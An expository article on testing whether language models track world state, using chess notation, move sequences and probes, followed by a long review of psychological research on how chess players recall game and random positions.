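# Testing whether language models track world state: random chess positions, illegal moves and probes

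## World state and what it means to track it

The world state is the set of facts at a given moment that determine what can happen next. State tracking means keeping a correct account of those facts as a sequence of actions changes them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates this with five people who each hold a coin. All the coins are dimes except Carl's, and then Alice and Carl trade. Anyone who can say that Alice now holds the coin that isn't a dime has tracked the world state through one action.

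Tracking world state reliably matters most when language models, programs that learn to predict text, act as agents and work through a long task step by step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed agent runs. The original fault was usually a wrong decision or a fabrication about the state of the task. It occurred a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after a median of another 67 per cent of the run. *World Model Science* (2026) describes agents that kept taking locally valid actions after their overall task state had become incorrect.

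Much of the research uses chess. The game starts from one fixed position, involves no chance or hidden information, and follows exact rules, so a short program can work out the true state after any sequence of moves and check a model's answer. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed chess as a test largely for that reason.

### The transition rule

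One line of notation covers the coins, chess and most of what follows. In the form that Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, use for chess, with slightly different lettering, it is

s(t) = δ(s(t−1), a(t))

Here t counts actions, a(t) is the action at step t, s(t−1) is the state just before it, and s(t) is the state just after. The starting state is s(0). The transition rule, δ (delta), gives the next state from the present state and an action. For a light switch, the rule is that "flip" changes on to off and off to on. The rule for chess is more complicated because a capture removes a piece, castling moves two pieces at once, and a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a different piece.

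Applying δ repeatedly from s(0) gives the state after any number of actions, so the starting state and the sequence of actions determine the final state. Because each state is computed from the previous one, a mistake about s(3) usually carries into s(4) and every state after it, unless a later action corrects it, for example by capturing the misplaced piece.

The rule must also handle actions that the game forbids. FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, defines an illegal move as one that fails the requirements for how the pieces move, which include not leaving one's own king under attack. Harang and colleagues use a special error state, and δ sends every forbidden action to it. FIDE also calls a position illegal when no series of legal moves could have reached it.

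### One position by two routes

Chess players record a game as a list of moves. Each square is named by its column, or file (a to h, from White's left), and its row, or rank (1 to 8, from White's side). Each move is written as a capital letter for the piece (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) followed by the square where it lands. In 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, White moves a pawn to e4 and Black moves one to e5, then White moves a knight to f3 and Black moves one to c6.

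A move list gives the actions. For the states, chess software uses Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, which fits a position into one line of text with six fields. David Forsyth, a Scottish newspaper journalist, devised the original in the nineteenth century, and Steven Edwards extended it for computers in the 1994 standard that *PGN Reference* reproduces. The four moves take the game through these states:

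| t | a(t) | s(t) in FEN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1` |
| 1 | e4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1` |
| 2 | e5 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2` |
| 3 | Nf3 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |
| 4 | Nc6 | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3` |

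The first field of the last line lists the pieces rank by rank, from the eighth down to the first, and from the a-file to the h-file within each rank. Lowercase letters stand for Black, capitals for White, and digits for runs of empty squares. The eighth rank has a black rook on a8, one empty square, and then a bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight and rook. The seventh has four black pawns, an empty square where the e-pawn stood, and three more pawns. The sixth has two empty squares, a black knight on c6, and five empty squares. A black pawn on e5, a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 are each alone on their ranks. The second rank has White's remaining pawns, with e2 empty, and the first has White's remaining pieces, with the knight's starting square, g1, empty.

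The other five fields are short:

- `w`: White is to move.
- `KQkq`: both players still have the right to castle, a joint move of king and rook, on the king's side and on the queen's side.
- `-`: there is no en passant square. En passant is a special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares, and it is available only on the very next move.
- `2`: two single moves have gone by since the last pawn move or capture. Players need this count for a rule about draws.
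- `3`: the third full move, one by each side, is about to begin.

The same four moves in another order, 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5, put every piece on the same square, but the FEN line now ends `w KQkq e6 0 3`. The clock is at 0 because a pawn moved last. The e6 appears because the 1994 standard records the square behind any pawn that has just advanced two squares, even when, as here, no enemy pawn is in place to capture it. FIDE treats two positions as the same when the same player has the move, the same pieces occupy the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. By that rule, both move orders reach the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models on this property: sequences that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations.

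Conversely, the same arrangement of pieces can belong to two different states. If the first game continues 3.Rg1 Rb8 4.Rh1 Ra8, every piece ends up where it was before and White is again to move, but the castling field has shrunk to `Qk` because a player can never castle with a rook that has already moved. World state in chess therefore includes the side to move, castling rights and en passant as well as the pieces. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) also includes both move counters in the state that a model has to recover. Even a complete FEN line leaves out the earlier positions that an arbiter needs to rule on a draw by repetition. Testers partly choose what counts as the state, and a high score is easier to get on piece placement alone than on the whole FEN line.

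Whether a move is legal depends on this state and can't be determined from the move alone. After 1.Nf3 Nc6, the move 2.Bb5 is illegal because White's pawn on e2 blocks the bishop. If the game continues 2.e4 e5, the same text, Bb5, is a legal move.

### What a language model has to work with

A language model operates on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or the name of a square. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the text is a chess game, the model receives only the list of moves, not the board. Toshniwal and colleagues explain that to produce a legal move, the model has to infer whose turn it is, represent where all the pieces are, select one that can move, and find a square where that piece may go.

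Standard chess notation identifies the piece that moves, as in "Nf3" for a knight moving to f3. Many experiments instead use UCI notation, which gives only the starting and ending squares. The same move becomes "g1f3", and the model has to keep track of what stands on g1 to know that a knight moved. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier for this reason.

A model can answer such a task at once or after written reasoning, and the difference is large. When it answers at once, the first token of the answer comes from a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so all the updates have to fit into that pass whether there are four moves or eighty. With written reasoning, the model first produces intermediate text, and each token becomes input for the next ones. It can write down the position after move one and use that to work out the position after move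 two, which splits the job into single applications of δ. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as using the context as a form of memory for intermediate states.

Merrill and colleagues proved that tracking chess moves in UCI notation is as hard as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, no transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with a fixed number of layers can do this in one pass for sequences of every length. The proof concerns move sequences of unlimited length that start from a specially arranged board, so it does not show what a large model can do with an ordinary game of forty moves.

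He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, saw the same divide in experiments. They trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a sequence of operations, such as rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote down the running result after each operation solved every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that didn't write down these results handled short sequences but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only increased the length at which they failed.

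A test of state tracking can therefore ask either whether the model tracks state when it answers immediately or whether it does so when it reasons in writing first. A model that fails when answering immediately may still succeed after written reasoning. That success depends on the model's notes as well as the model, which is often all a user needs, but it is weaker evidence of what a single pass computes.

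### Behavioural tests and probes

A behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester can ask for the next move and check whether it is legal, ask for the FEN line and compare it with the true one, or supply two move lists that reach the same position and see whether the model treats them alike. Toshniwal and colleagues use a version that needs no question in words. They feed the model e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, which is the game above with one more move by each side, and then the single token f1. The next token ought to be a square that the bishop on f1 can reach: e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 suggests that the model has lost track of what kind of piece stands on f1, since bishops can't move sideways, while g2 suggests that it has lost track of the pawn on g2. Such tests work on any model that accepts text, including commercial models whose internals are not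 public.

A probe tests whether information about the state can be read from a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe the usual procedure, which leaves the model unchanged. Researchers collect its internal activity on one set of sequences, train a small classifier to predict some fact about the state from those numbers, and measure the classifier's accuracy on sequences held back from training. For chess, the fact might be what stands on c6, with thirteen possible answers (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour), and a full set of probes has one such classifier for each of the 64 squares. The classifier is often linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest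 total. If it succeeds on new games, the activity contained information about c6, but this does not show that the model used that information to choose its move.

### Computed state or familiar sequence

A correct answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 is among the most common in chess, and 3.Bb5, the start of the Ruy Lopez opening, has followed it in a vast number of recorded games. A model could output Bb5 because it has computed where the pieces are and found the bishop's diagonal clear, or just because that text tends to come next. It could also reproduce the position's FEN line from memory, since it may have met that line many times in training. Walker and Lyons point out that high accuracy on whole benchmarks of human games may likewise reflect memorised openings, common tactical motifs or likely arrangements of pieces.

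If the rules forbid little, a model can give correct answers without tracking the board, even on a sequence that is new to it. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme case, a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns and the only invalid move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks among them at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states. Chess is much stricter, but a model's share of valid moves still has to be compared with the share it could achieve with no information about the board.

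Psychologists faced a similar ambiguity with people. A strong chess player who rebuilds a position from memory after a glance might have an unusually good memory, or might recognise familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. Psychologists distinguished these explanations by comparing positions from real games with randomly arranged pieces. The question for language models is whether comparing familiar and random material can also show that a model correctly tracks a changing situation, and whether this gives clearer evidence than a probe does.

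## How chess players recall game positions and random positions

In the standard recall experiment, a chess player looks at a position for about five seconds, then rebuilds it from memory on an empty board. The score is the number of pieces placed on the correct squares. The player doesn't have to choose a move or judge who is winning.

In Chase and Simon's (1973) version, described in *Perception in Chess*, two boards stood side by side with a partition between them. One held the position, and the other was empty, with a full set of pieces beside it. The experimenters removed the partition for five seconds, then put it back. The player had unlimited time to place pieces but rarely took more than a minute. If the attempt was imperfect, the experimenters cleared the player's board and showed the same position for another five seconds, repeating this until the player got every piece right.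 Psychologists usually compare scores from the first attempt.

### The first experiments

In 1927, three Soviet psychologists, Djakow, Petrowski and Rudik, showed a chess position for a full minute to masters and to people who did not play chess. The masters remembered more of it, as Gobet and Simon recount in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996). The comparison was poor because the non-players were probably unfamiliar with the pieces, and because the position was a composed chess problem, an artificial puzzle that differs from a normal game position but is far from random. The psychologists also gave the masters general psychological tests, including one on memory for patterns in an eight-by-eight grid. The masters did better than other people only when the material involved chess, and this result has held up better than the first.

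The short exposure comes from Adriaan de Groot, who ran his experiments between 1938 and 1943 as a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. His thesis appeared in Dutch in 1946. In the English version, *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he explains that he mainly studied how players choose a move, so he had them think aloud over unfamiliar positions. Masters did better, as he expected, but contrary to his expectation they did not calculate more deeply.

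A large difference did appear in a smaller series of experiments on perception. De Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from master games for between 2 and 15 seconds and asked them to reconstruct them. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (Hearst, 2009) gives the results for one position with 22 pieces. The grandmaster Max Euwe placed all 22 correctly. De Groot, a weak master who took part himself, placed 21, an expert placed 16 and an average player 9. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), the grandmaster averaged 93 per cent after two to five seconds, and the weakest player barely reached 50 per cent. Four people are a very small sample, but later experimenters have repeated the result many times.

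### The random board as a control

De Groot's scores alone can't show whether the masters had better memories or recognised chunks. Players might also have placed some pieces using general knowledge of chess rather than memory of the position. Chase and Simon cite a later finding of de Groot's that people can get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right just by setting up a typical position from master play.

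To make a random board, the experimenter puts the pieces from a real position on random squares. The player has just as many pieces to remember, but the usual formations are gone and knowing where pieces tend to stand no longer helps. Masters should still recall more than weaker players if they simply have better memories, but they should lose their lead if it depends on knowledge of ordinary positions.

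De Groot and his students compared players' recall of game positions and random positions in Amsterdam in 1964. Players of every strength did equally badly on the random positions. Gobet (1998), in *Memory for the Meaningless*, reports that the researchers thought the result too obvious to publish, so it reached a wide audience only when Chase and Simon replicated it in 1973.

Chase and Simon tested how well a master, a class A player (a strong club player, two grades below master) and a beginner could recall chess positions. Each saw five middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, five endgame positions with 12 to 15 pieces, and four random arrangements, two of middle-game pieces and two of endgame pieces. On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On the endgames, they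 placed about eight, seven and four. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions. The random boards were so hard that the experimenters didn't make anyone continue until the board was perfect.

The master's score of 16 pieces was well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's strongest players typically managed. Chase and Simon suspected that their choice of positions was responsible. Some positions came from games between weaker players, and several came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that some looked "unreasonable". With nine new positions from master games, none in mid-exchange, the master's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, the class A player's from 34 to 49, and the beginner's from 18 to 33. Real positions therefore differ a good deal in how easy they are to remember,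 so a comparison with random positions depends partly on which real ones the experimenter picks.

The master recognised the actual game behind four of the nine new positions, each time within a second. Recognition made almost no difference, as the master scored 83 per cent on those four and 79 per cent on the other five. So the master was not relying on memorised games, and general knowledge of chess positions seems to have been enough.

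In psychology textbooks, the lesson of this experiment is that experts remember meaningful material better than novices do, but lose that advantage when the material is scrambled. Researchers found the same basic pattern in the board game Go, bridge, electronics, computer programming and basketball. The chess result demonstrated that expertise comes from knowledge, but the published evidence that the advantage disappears completely came from only three players, who each saw four random boards.

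### The advantage that remains

Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon came to doubt the accepted result while working on a computer simulation of chess memory. The program learned familiar groups of pieces by scanning master games. As it learned more of them, its recall of real positions improved, as expected, but its recall of random positions also improved slightly, so they went back to the earlier experiments.

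They looked for studies that showed fully random boards with an average of at least 20 pieces for no more than ten seconds, and found 13. In 12 of these, the strongest group of players remembered more than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the master did worst. These are seven of the 13, including work by Frey and Adesman, by Gold and Opwis, and by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma:

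| Experiment | Players | Seconds shown | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon, 1973 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Frey and Adesman, 1976 | 13 | 8 | 2.0 | – | 2.5 |
| Saariluoma, 1984 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Gold and Opwis, 1992 | 40 | 10 | 3.0 | – | 4.3 |
| Saariluoma, 1994 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | – | 6.0 |
| Gobet and Simon, first of two | 13 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
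| Gobet and Simon, second of two | 25 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The last three columns give the average number of pieces each group placed correctly on a random board. A dash means that the experiment had only two groups. The groups differ in strength between experiments, so the rows are not directly comparable.

In most of the 13 experiments, the difference was too small and the players too few for the result to be statistically significant, but the pattern across all of them is much harder to attribute to chance. If skill made no difference, either group would be equally likely to come out ahead each time, and the 13 experiments could turn out in 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely ways. The strongest group wins all 13 in one of these and exactly 12 in another 13, so its probability of winning at least 12 is 14/8,192, or about .0017. A separate analysis of the average scores also found a reliable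 effect of skill.

The effect of skill on recall of random positions is small, however. Gobet and Simon measured it in Elo points, the units of the rating system for competitive players. A gap of 400 points, such as that between a club player rated 1700 and an expert rated 2100, corresponded to about one extra piece recalled on random boards and about five on game positions. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet gives the average on random boards as 5.5 pieces for masters and 2.6 for players rated below 1600, so even masters failed to recall most of the pieces.

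Neil Charness, another psychologist who studied chess, suggested to Gobet and Simon that masters might simply guess more often and more accurately. Gobet and Simon rejected this for two reasons. An earlier study by Jongman had found that strong players were no better than weaker ones at guessing how likely a piece was to stand on a given square in real games, so they were unlikely to guess better on random boards. And if masters guessed more often, they should also put more pieces on wrong squares. In one of Gobet and Simon's experiments with five seconds of viewing, masters misplaced an average of 2.4 pieces per random board, experts 5.5 and class A players 3.9. In another, the figures were 1.0, 3.1 and 3.4. These results give no sign that masters guess more, though they don't prove that masters guess less, because the differences were not statistically significant and came from one research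 group.

Better general memory is also an unlikely explanation. In the few available studies, Gobet and Simon found no evidence that chess players do better than others on mental tests unrelated to chess. The one exception was a strong player who was also a memory expert. Their explanation is that masters know many more chunks, a few of which appear on a random board by chance.

Stronger players' advantage on random positions also depends on viewing time. Gobet's *Memory for the Meaningless* describes an experiment with 20 players and viewing times from one second to a minute. Averaged over times of up to ten seconds, grandmasters and international masters recalled 23.7 per cent of a random board, experts 17.0 per cent and class A players 11.7 per cent. The gap appeared at every viewing time and widened as the time increased. The same masters correctly placed about 70 per cent of a game position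 after one second. In *Recall of Random and Non Random Chess Positions*, Lories (1987) found that strong players with a full minute to look did better than weaker ones on both random and non-random positions, although the random positions kept some structure.

Stronger players' advantage also does not depend on one way of scrambling the pieces. In *The role of constraints in expert memory*, Gobet and Waters tested 36 players of widely varying strength on boards randomised by several methods, and the stronger players still remembered more.

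### Random material in other fields

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, asked whether the same was true outside chess. They collected experiments in which experts and less experienced people tried to remember scrambled material from the experts' field. Programmers saw the lines of a program in random order, musicians saw shuffled notes, bridge players saw hands without their usual structure, and taxi drivers heard random lists of streets. They included an experiment only if it shuffled all the elements and its novices had some familiarity with the material. The second condition excluded comparisons with complete outsiders, like the one that weakened the 1927 study.

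Experts recalled more in 49 of 55 comparisons. For 28 of these, with 903 participants in all, the published data were good enough to calculate a correlation between expertise and recall. The average was .41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This figure is probably too high, because small studies with weak results are less likely to be published. A statistical correction for the missing studies lowered it to .29, still clearly above zero.

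The average correlation was .42 for games, .36 for programming and .69 for music. It was .30 for sport and .24 for the remaining fields, but each of these averages came from only three samples, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Sala and Gobet think the correlation was higher for music because the material was less random. In several of the music experiments, people had to remember only five notes, each in one of nine places, whereas a random chess board usually has 20 to 25 pieces on 64 squares. Because the notes have far fewer possible arrangements, shuffling them is more likely to produce a pattern a musician knows. Material described as "random" can therefore contain many patterns familiar to an expert or almost none.

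### Dictated games

A player in the standard recall experiment sees the whole position at once. The world state does not change, so the player never has to apply the transition rule. Blindfold chess is closer to what a language model does with a move list, because the players hear each move and have to work out the position without seeing a board. De Groot writes that any player of master strength can manage at least four such games at the same time, and lists George Koltanowski with 50.

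In 1991, Saariluoma used blindfold chess to test players' memory. He read out the moves of a game, one every two seconds, and asked the players after 15 and 25 moves to say where all the pieces were. The notation gave both the starting and landing squares, as in "Ng1-f3" (Campitelli and Gobet, *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*). Some games were real, some consisted of random legal moves from the normal starting position, and others consisted of random moves that could break the rules.

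*Expert Memory* reports that after 15 moves, masters could locate the pieces almost perfectly in both real games and random legal games. After 25 moves, they were still close to 90 per cent correct in real games but had dropped to 60 per cent in random legal games. Masters did better than novices in both conditions. When the moves could be illegal, masters' recall was below 20 per cent, only a little better than that of novices.

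The masters had almost certainly never seen those random legal games, so their near-perfect scores after 15 moves are good evidence that people can update a position without already knowing the sequence of moves. Familiarity still helped. Saariluoma's explanation, which Campitelli and Gobet adopt, is that random legal moves take a game away from familiar positions only slowly, so masters can still recognise many groups of pieces. By move 25 there are fewer left to recognise. The number of moves can't explain why recall was worse for the random games by then, since the real games had just as many moves and recall of them hardly suffered.

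The failure on illegal games is more surprising. Each dictated move named both squares, so a listener could in principle ignore the rules and move whatever stood on the first square to the second. The masters' low scores suggest that they rely heavily on positions making sense. If they had kept an accurate picture of all 64 squares and updated it mechanically, illegal moves should have been nearly as easy to follow as legal ones. Another possible explanation is that two seconds a move left them no time to recover from the surprise of an illegal one.

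Time matters in other versions of the task too. When Saariluoma dictated positions one piece at a time, with two or four seconds per piece, strong players remembered both game and random positions better than weak players did. In a further experiment, Chase and Simon found that recall of random move sequences improved with skill. They suggested that the total exposure of about two minutes gave players time to store the material more permanently. In later blindfold experiments by Saariluoma and Kalakoski, weaker players improved when they had more time but did not catch up with stronger ones.

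Saariluoma also gave players a second task while they listened. Visual tasks made them worse at following the game, but tasks that only occupied their speech did not. The same tasks had no effect after the dictation ended, so players seem to turn the spoken moves into a spatial layout as they hear them, instead of remembering the words and working out the board at the end. Saariluoma and Kalakoski found that it made no difference whether players heard the moves or saw them one at a time on a screen.

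All these tests measure how much of a position someone has retained, not whether they know how the pieces move. Chase and Simon's master placed about two pieces correctly on a random board but still knew the rules of chess. In another part of the experiment, the same three players copied boards that stayed in view, looking across as often as they liked. The pieces they placed after a single glance tended to be ones that stood next to each other and attacked or defended one another, on random boards as well as real ones, even though such groups are rarer on random boards. The players could still see how the pieces related to each other while the board was in front of them, but they could not remember 25 unrelated locations after five seconds.

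## Chunks, templates and rival explanations

Chase and Simon explained their results with chunking theory, which combines a very large long-term memory with a very small short-term memory. Years of play and study fill long-term memory with chunks. One example is a white king on g1 with pawns on f2, g2 and h2 and a knight on f3, a common arrangement after White castles kingside. A player who knows this chunk can hold a single pointer to it in short-term memory, instead of five pieces and their squares, and later use the pointer to put all five pieces on the empty board.

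### Recognising a chunk

According to the theory, players find the right chunk among thousands using a discrimination net, a branching series of tests. One test might be whether the white king stands on g1. If it does, the next might be whether a white pawn stands on f2. Each result determines the next test, until the path ends at a node that contains a chunk.

In *Memory for the Meaningless*, Gobet lists the times he assumed in a computer version of the theory: 10 milliseconds for a test, 50 milliseconds to put a pointer in short-term memory, and eight seconds to learn a new chunk. Five tests and a pointer take a tenth of a second. At these speeds, a player who sees a position for five seconds can recognise many chunks but can't learn a new one.

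The number of pieces recalled is then roughly

pieces recalled = chunks held in short-term memory × average pieces per chunk

Players with the same short-term memory capacity can get very different scores if their chunks differ in size. If short-term memory holds four chunks, a master whose chunks average four pieces will place 16 pieces, a class A player whose chunks average two will place eight, and a beginner, for whom every piece is separate, will place four. Chase and Simon's three players had roughly these scores on real middle-game positions. The example simplifies, because chunks can overlap and Chase and Simon's master recalled more chunks as well as larger ones.

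Chase and Simon identified chunks from pauses, treating pieces placed less than two seconds apart as one chunk. They found that successive pieces within a chunk were much more likely to attack or defend one another, stand close together or share a colour than successive pieces separated by a longer pause. Gobet reports other evidence in *Expert Memory*, from experiments that showed or named pieces one at a time. Players remembered more when the order followed the chunks than when it followed the columns of the board or was random.

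### The estimate of 50,000

In 1973, Simon and Gilmartin wrote a program, MAPP, that learned chunks and used them to recall positions. It recalled them better than a class A player but worse than a master. They extrapolated from its scores to estimate that top players store between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Psychologists usually quote 50,000, roughly the number of words an educated person knows.

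The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it depends on the program. In *The role of constraints in expert memory*, Gobet and Waters used a later program to grow networks of many sizes, then picked those whose recall of game positions came closest to people's. The best match for grandmasters had about 300,000 chunks, and the best match for a group of masters and experts had about 15,000.

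### Familiar groups on random boards

Gobet and Simon attribute experts' small lead on random boards to a few familiar groups that appear there by chance. This explanation follows from chunking theory. If one of the four chunks in the example is a familiar group of three pieces and the others are single pieces, the player places six pieces instead of four. Someone who knows more chunks is more likely to find such a group.

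They had expected this advantage because of a simulation called CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and REtrieval STructures). *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes runs of a simplified version. The program sampled twenty squares at random in each of several thousand grandmaster positions and added the patterns it found around them to its discrimination net. In the recall test it again sampled twenty squares, about as many as a person looks at in five seconds. A piece counted as recalled if a recognised chunk had it on the correct square. As the net grew to 70,000 nodes, recall of random boards rose slowly to 23.4 per cent.

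According to Gobet and Simon's review of the 13 experiments, the increase was logarithmic, so each tenfold rise in the number of chunks adds about the same amount to recall. In Gobet's *Memory for the Meaningless*, CHREST recalled 10.5, 15.6 and 20.3 per cent of random boards with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes, a gain of about five percentage points each time. These scores were slightly below those of the class A players, experts and masters in the experiment with varied viewing times, though Gobet matched the three networks to the three groups only loosely.

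Chance chunks probably don't fully explain how people remember random boards. Gobet and Simon saw players place groups of up to six or seven pieces on these boards, and some of these groups were unfamiliar. They suggest that players may also describe what they see, for example as three white pawns on a diagonal starting from a1. Masters also know the geometry of the board better, which could help them remember such descriptions.

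### Mirrored boards

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the estimate of 50,000 chunks was far too high. If players store a group of pieces without its colour or its place on the board, one chunk can cover many versions of the same group, and about 2,500 chunks might be enough.

Gobet and Simon tested this idea with mirrored positions, which other researchers have since given to language models. They showed 25 players some game positions unchanged, some with left and right swapped, some with White's and Black's positions swapped, and some with both changes. Swapping left and right moves a king on g1 to b1, and its pawns on f2, g2 and h2 to c2, b2 and a2. Every piece still attacks and defends the same pieces, and the position is just as good for each side unless a player can still castle. If chunks contain only relations between pieces, mirroring should make no difference.

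Exchanging left and right lowered masters' recall from 77.3 to 62.9 per cent, experts' from 49.7 to 38.6, and class A players' from 34.5 to 27.5. Exchanging the colours alone had no reliable effect. The average loss from exchanging left and right was 10.3 percentage points, close to the 11.4 points lost by CHREST, which stores every chunk with its location. Recall probably fell because most kings castle on the king's side. After 20 moves, more than 80 per cent of kings are on the three files nearest the king's-side edge, and exchanging left and right moves them to the opposite side, where kings are rare.

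Saariluoma's experiments also showed that recall depends on where the pieces are on the board. He cut positions into quarters and combined quarters from four different games, keeping each in its original corner. Players recalled these combined positions about as well as game positions. When he moved all four quarters of one position to new corners, players recalled it almost as poorly as random boards.

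These results show that some chunks include location, but players may also have more general ones. Masters still recalled well over half of a mirrored position, far more than they recalled of a random one, and Gobet and Simon accept that masters use general concepts such as the fork, an attack on two pieces at once. They conclude that 50,000 chunks is not an excessive estimate, but they don't confirm the number.

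### Why the theory needed templates

Chunking theory had a more serious problem explaining why players still remember a position after doing another task. If they hold the position only as pointers in short-term memory, the other task should wipe it out. In 1976, Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them other work to do. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent. Even finding the best move in a different position reduced recall only slightly.

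Players can also remember several boards. Gobet and Simon showed them up to five in succession, for five seconds each. As the number of boards rose, players recalled a smaller share of each but more pieces in total. One player they trained in a memory technique recalled nine boards with more than 70 per cent accuracy, placing as many as 160 pieces, which is more than four pointers to small groups can account for.

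The chunks were also larger than Chase and Simon had measured. Simon and Gobet (2000), in *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, point out that players in the 1973 experiment picked up real pieces, so the number of pieces a hand can hold may have limited the size of the measured chunks. When players used a mouse, masters sometimes placed as many as 15 pieces without a long pause. Larger chunks could explain the good recall after a delay, but any exact arrangement of 15 pieces is rare, so a master would need an enormous number of such chunks.

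Gobet and Simon's template theory solves this by letting some chunks vary. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typically from a common opening, and slots for the details that differ from game to game. In CHREST, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes eight seconds. The program creates slots automatically during learning, when several branches below a large chunk differ in the same respect, such as which piece stands on a certain square. One pointer to a template can stand for most of a board, which explains why most players can cope with four or five boards. The filled slots are in long-term memory, so another task does not erase them.

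Templates also help explain why experts recall game positions much better than weaker players do, but random positions only slightly better. A random board almost never contains enough of a template's core for a master to recognise the template, so masters have to rely on ordinary chunks. On this account, their recall of a game position depends heavily on having seen similar positions before.

### Knowledge of the game as a whole

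Other psychologists think chess players remember a position mainly by understanding it. In Holding's theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters classify a position by its general themes and remember how it differs from a typical example. A random board has no such themes, so the theory predicts that masters have no advantage in remembering it.

Masters' small advantage on random boards is evidence against this, and Saariluoma's hybrids are stronger evidence. Players recall a board made from four different games almost as well as a real position, even though it has no common plan or opening.

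A later study gives the knowledge account more support. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* describes how David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang gave 79 players a recall task, a chess knowledge test and an experience questionnaire. Players who knew more about chess remembered more, even after the researchers controlled for experience. Lane and Chang argue that concepts help players organise positions that share no pattern of pieces, such as positions with a bad bishop, which is hemmed in by its own side's pawns. CHREST has no such concepts. However, the finding is only a correlation. Players who study more probably also learn more chunks, and their self-reported experience may not reflect that.

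### Long-term working memory

In 1995, Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that experts get around the limits of short-term memory by storing new information directly in long-term memory and finding it again with a retrieval structure, a practised system of cues. For chess, they suggested a mental board of 64 squares on which a player can store each piece in its place. This theory easily explains why recall survives an interruption.

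Gobet argues in *Expert Memory* that the theory also predicts too much. A mental board should work for any arrangement of pieces, so masters should do very well on random boards, but they don't. To store a full set of 32 pieces in five seconds, a player would need to store each one in about 160 milliseconds, while the other experts in Ericsson and Kintsch's paper needed at least a second per item. The theory also has difficulty explaining Saariluoma's dictated games, in which masters lost track of the pieces when the moves were illegal.

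Gobet concedes that the theory can also be read to mean that players mostly store familiar patterns instead of single pieces. That version fits the results for random boards, but it explains them mainly by pattern recognition, much as chunking theory does.

Ericsson and Kintsch replied that Gobet had misunderstood the theory's scope. According to Gobet's *Retrieval structures and schemata* (2000), they said they had meant the theory to explain how players choose moves, and had left out studies of expert memory except where superior memory was itself the skill. They also questioned how closely good recall and expert performance are linked. Gobet answered that their 1995 paper discusses chess memory experiments and that readers could reasonably take the theory to explain those experiments.

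Their reply makes random boards a weaker test of the theory, but it also means the theory explains less about recall. In *Long-Term Working Memory*, Gobet proposed a computer version of the theory for chess because the original left several mechanisms and timings unspecified. The dispute has lasted, and Delaney (2018) still describes long-term working memory and template theory as the two major accounts of experts' exceptional memory.

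### The constraint attunement hypothesis

In 1998, Vicente and Wang suggested that psychologists should examine the structure of the material to be remembered before proposing mental mechanisms. Their constraint attunement hypothesis holds that experts remember more when the material contains regularities relevant to the task and the experts attend to them. In chess, these regularities include which pieces are on the board, how they may move, tactics, strategy and the aim of winning. The more of them a position contains, the larger the experts' advantage can be. Fully random material contains none, so experts should have no advantage.

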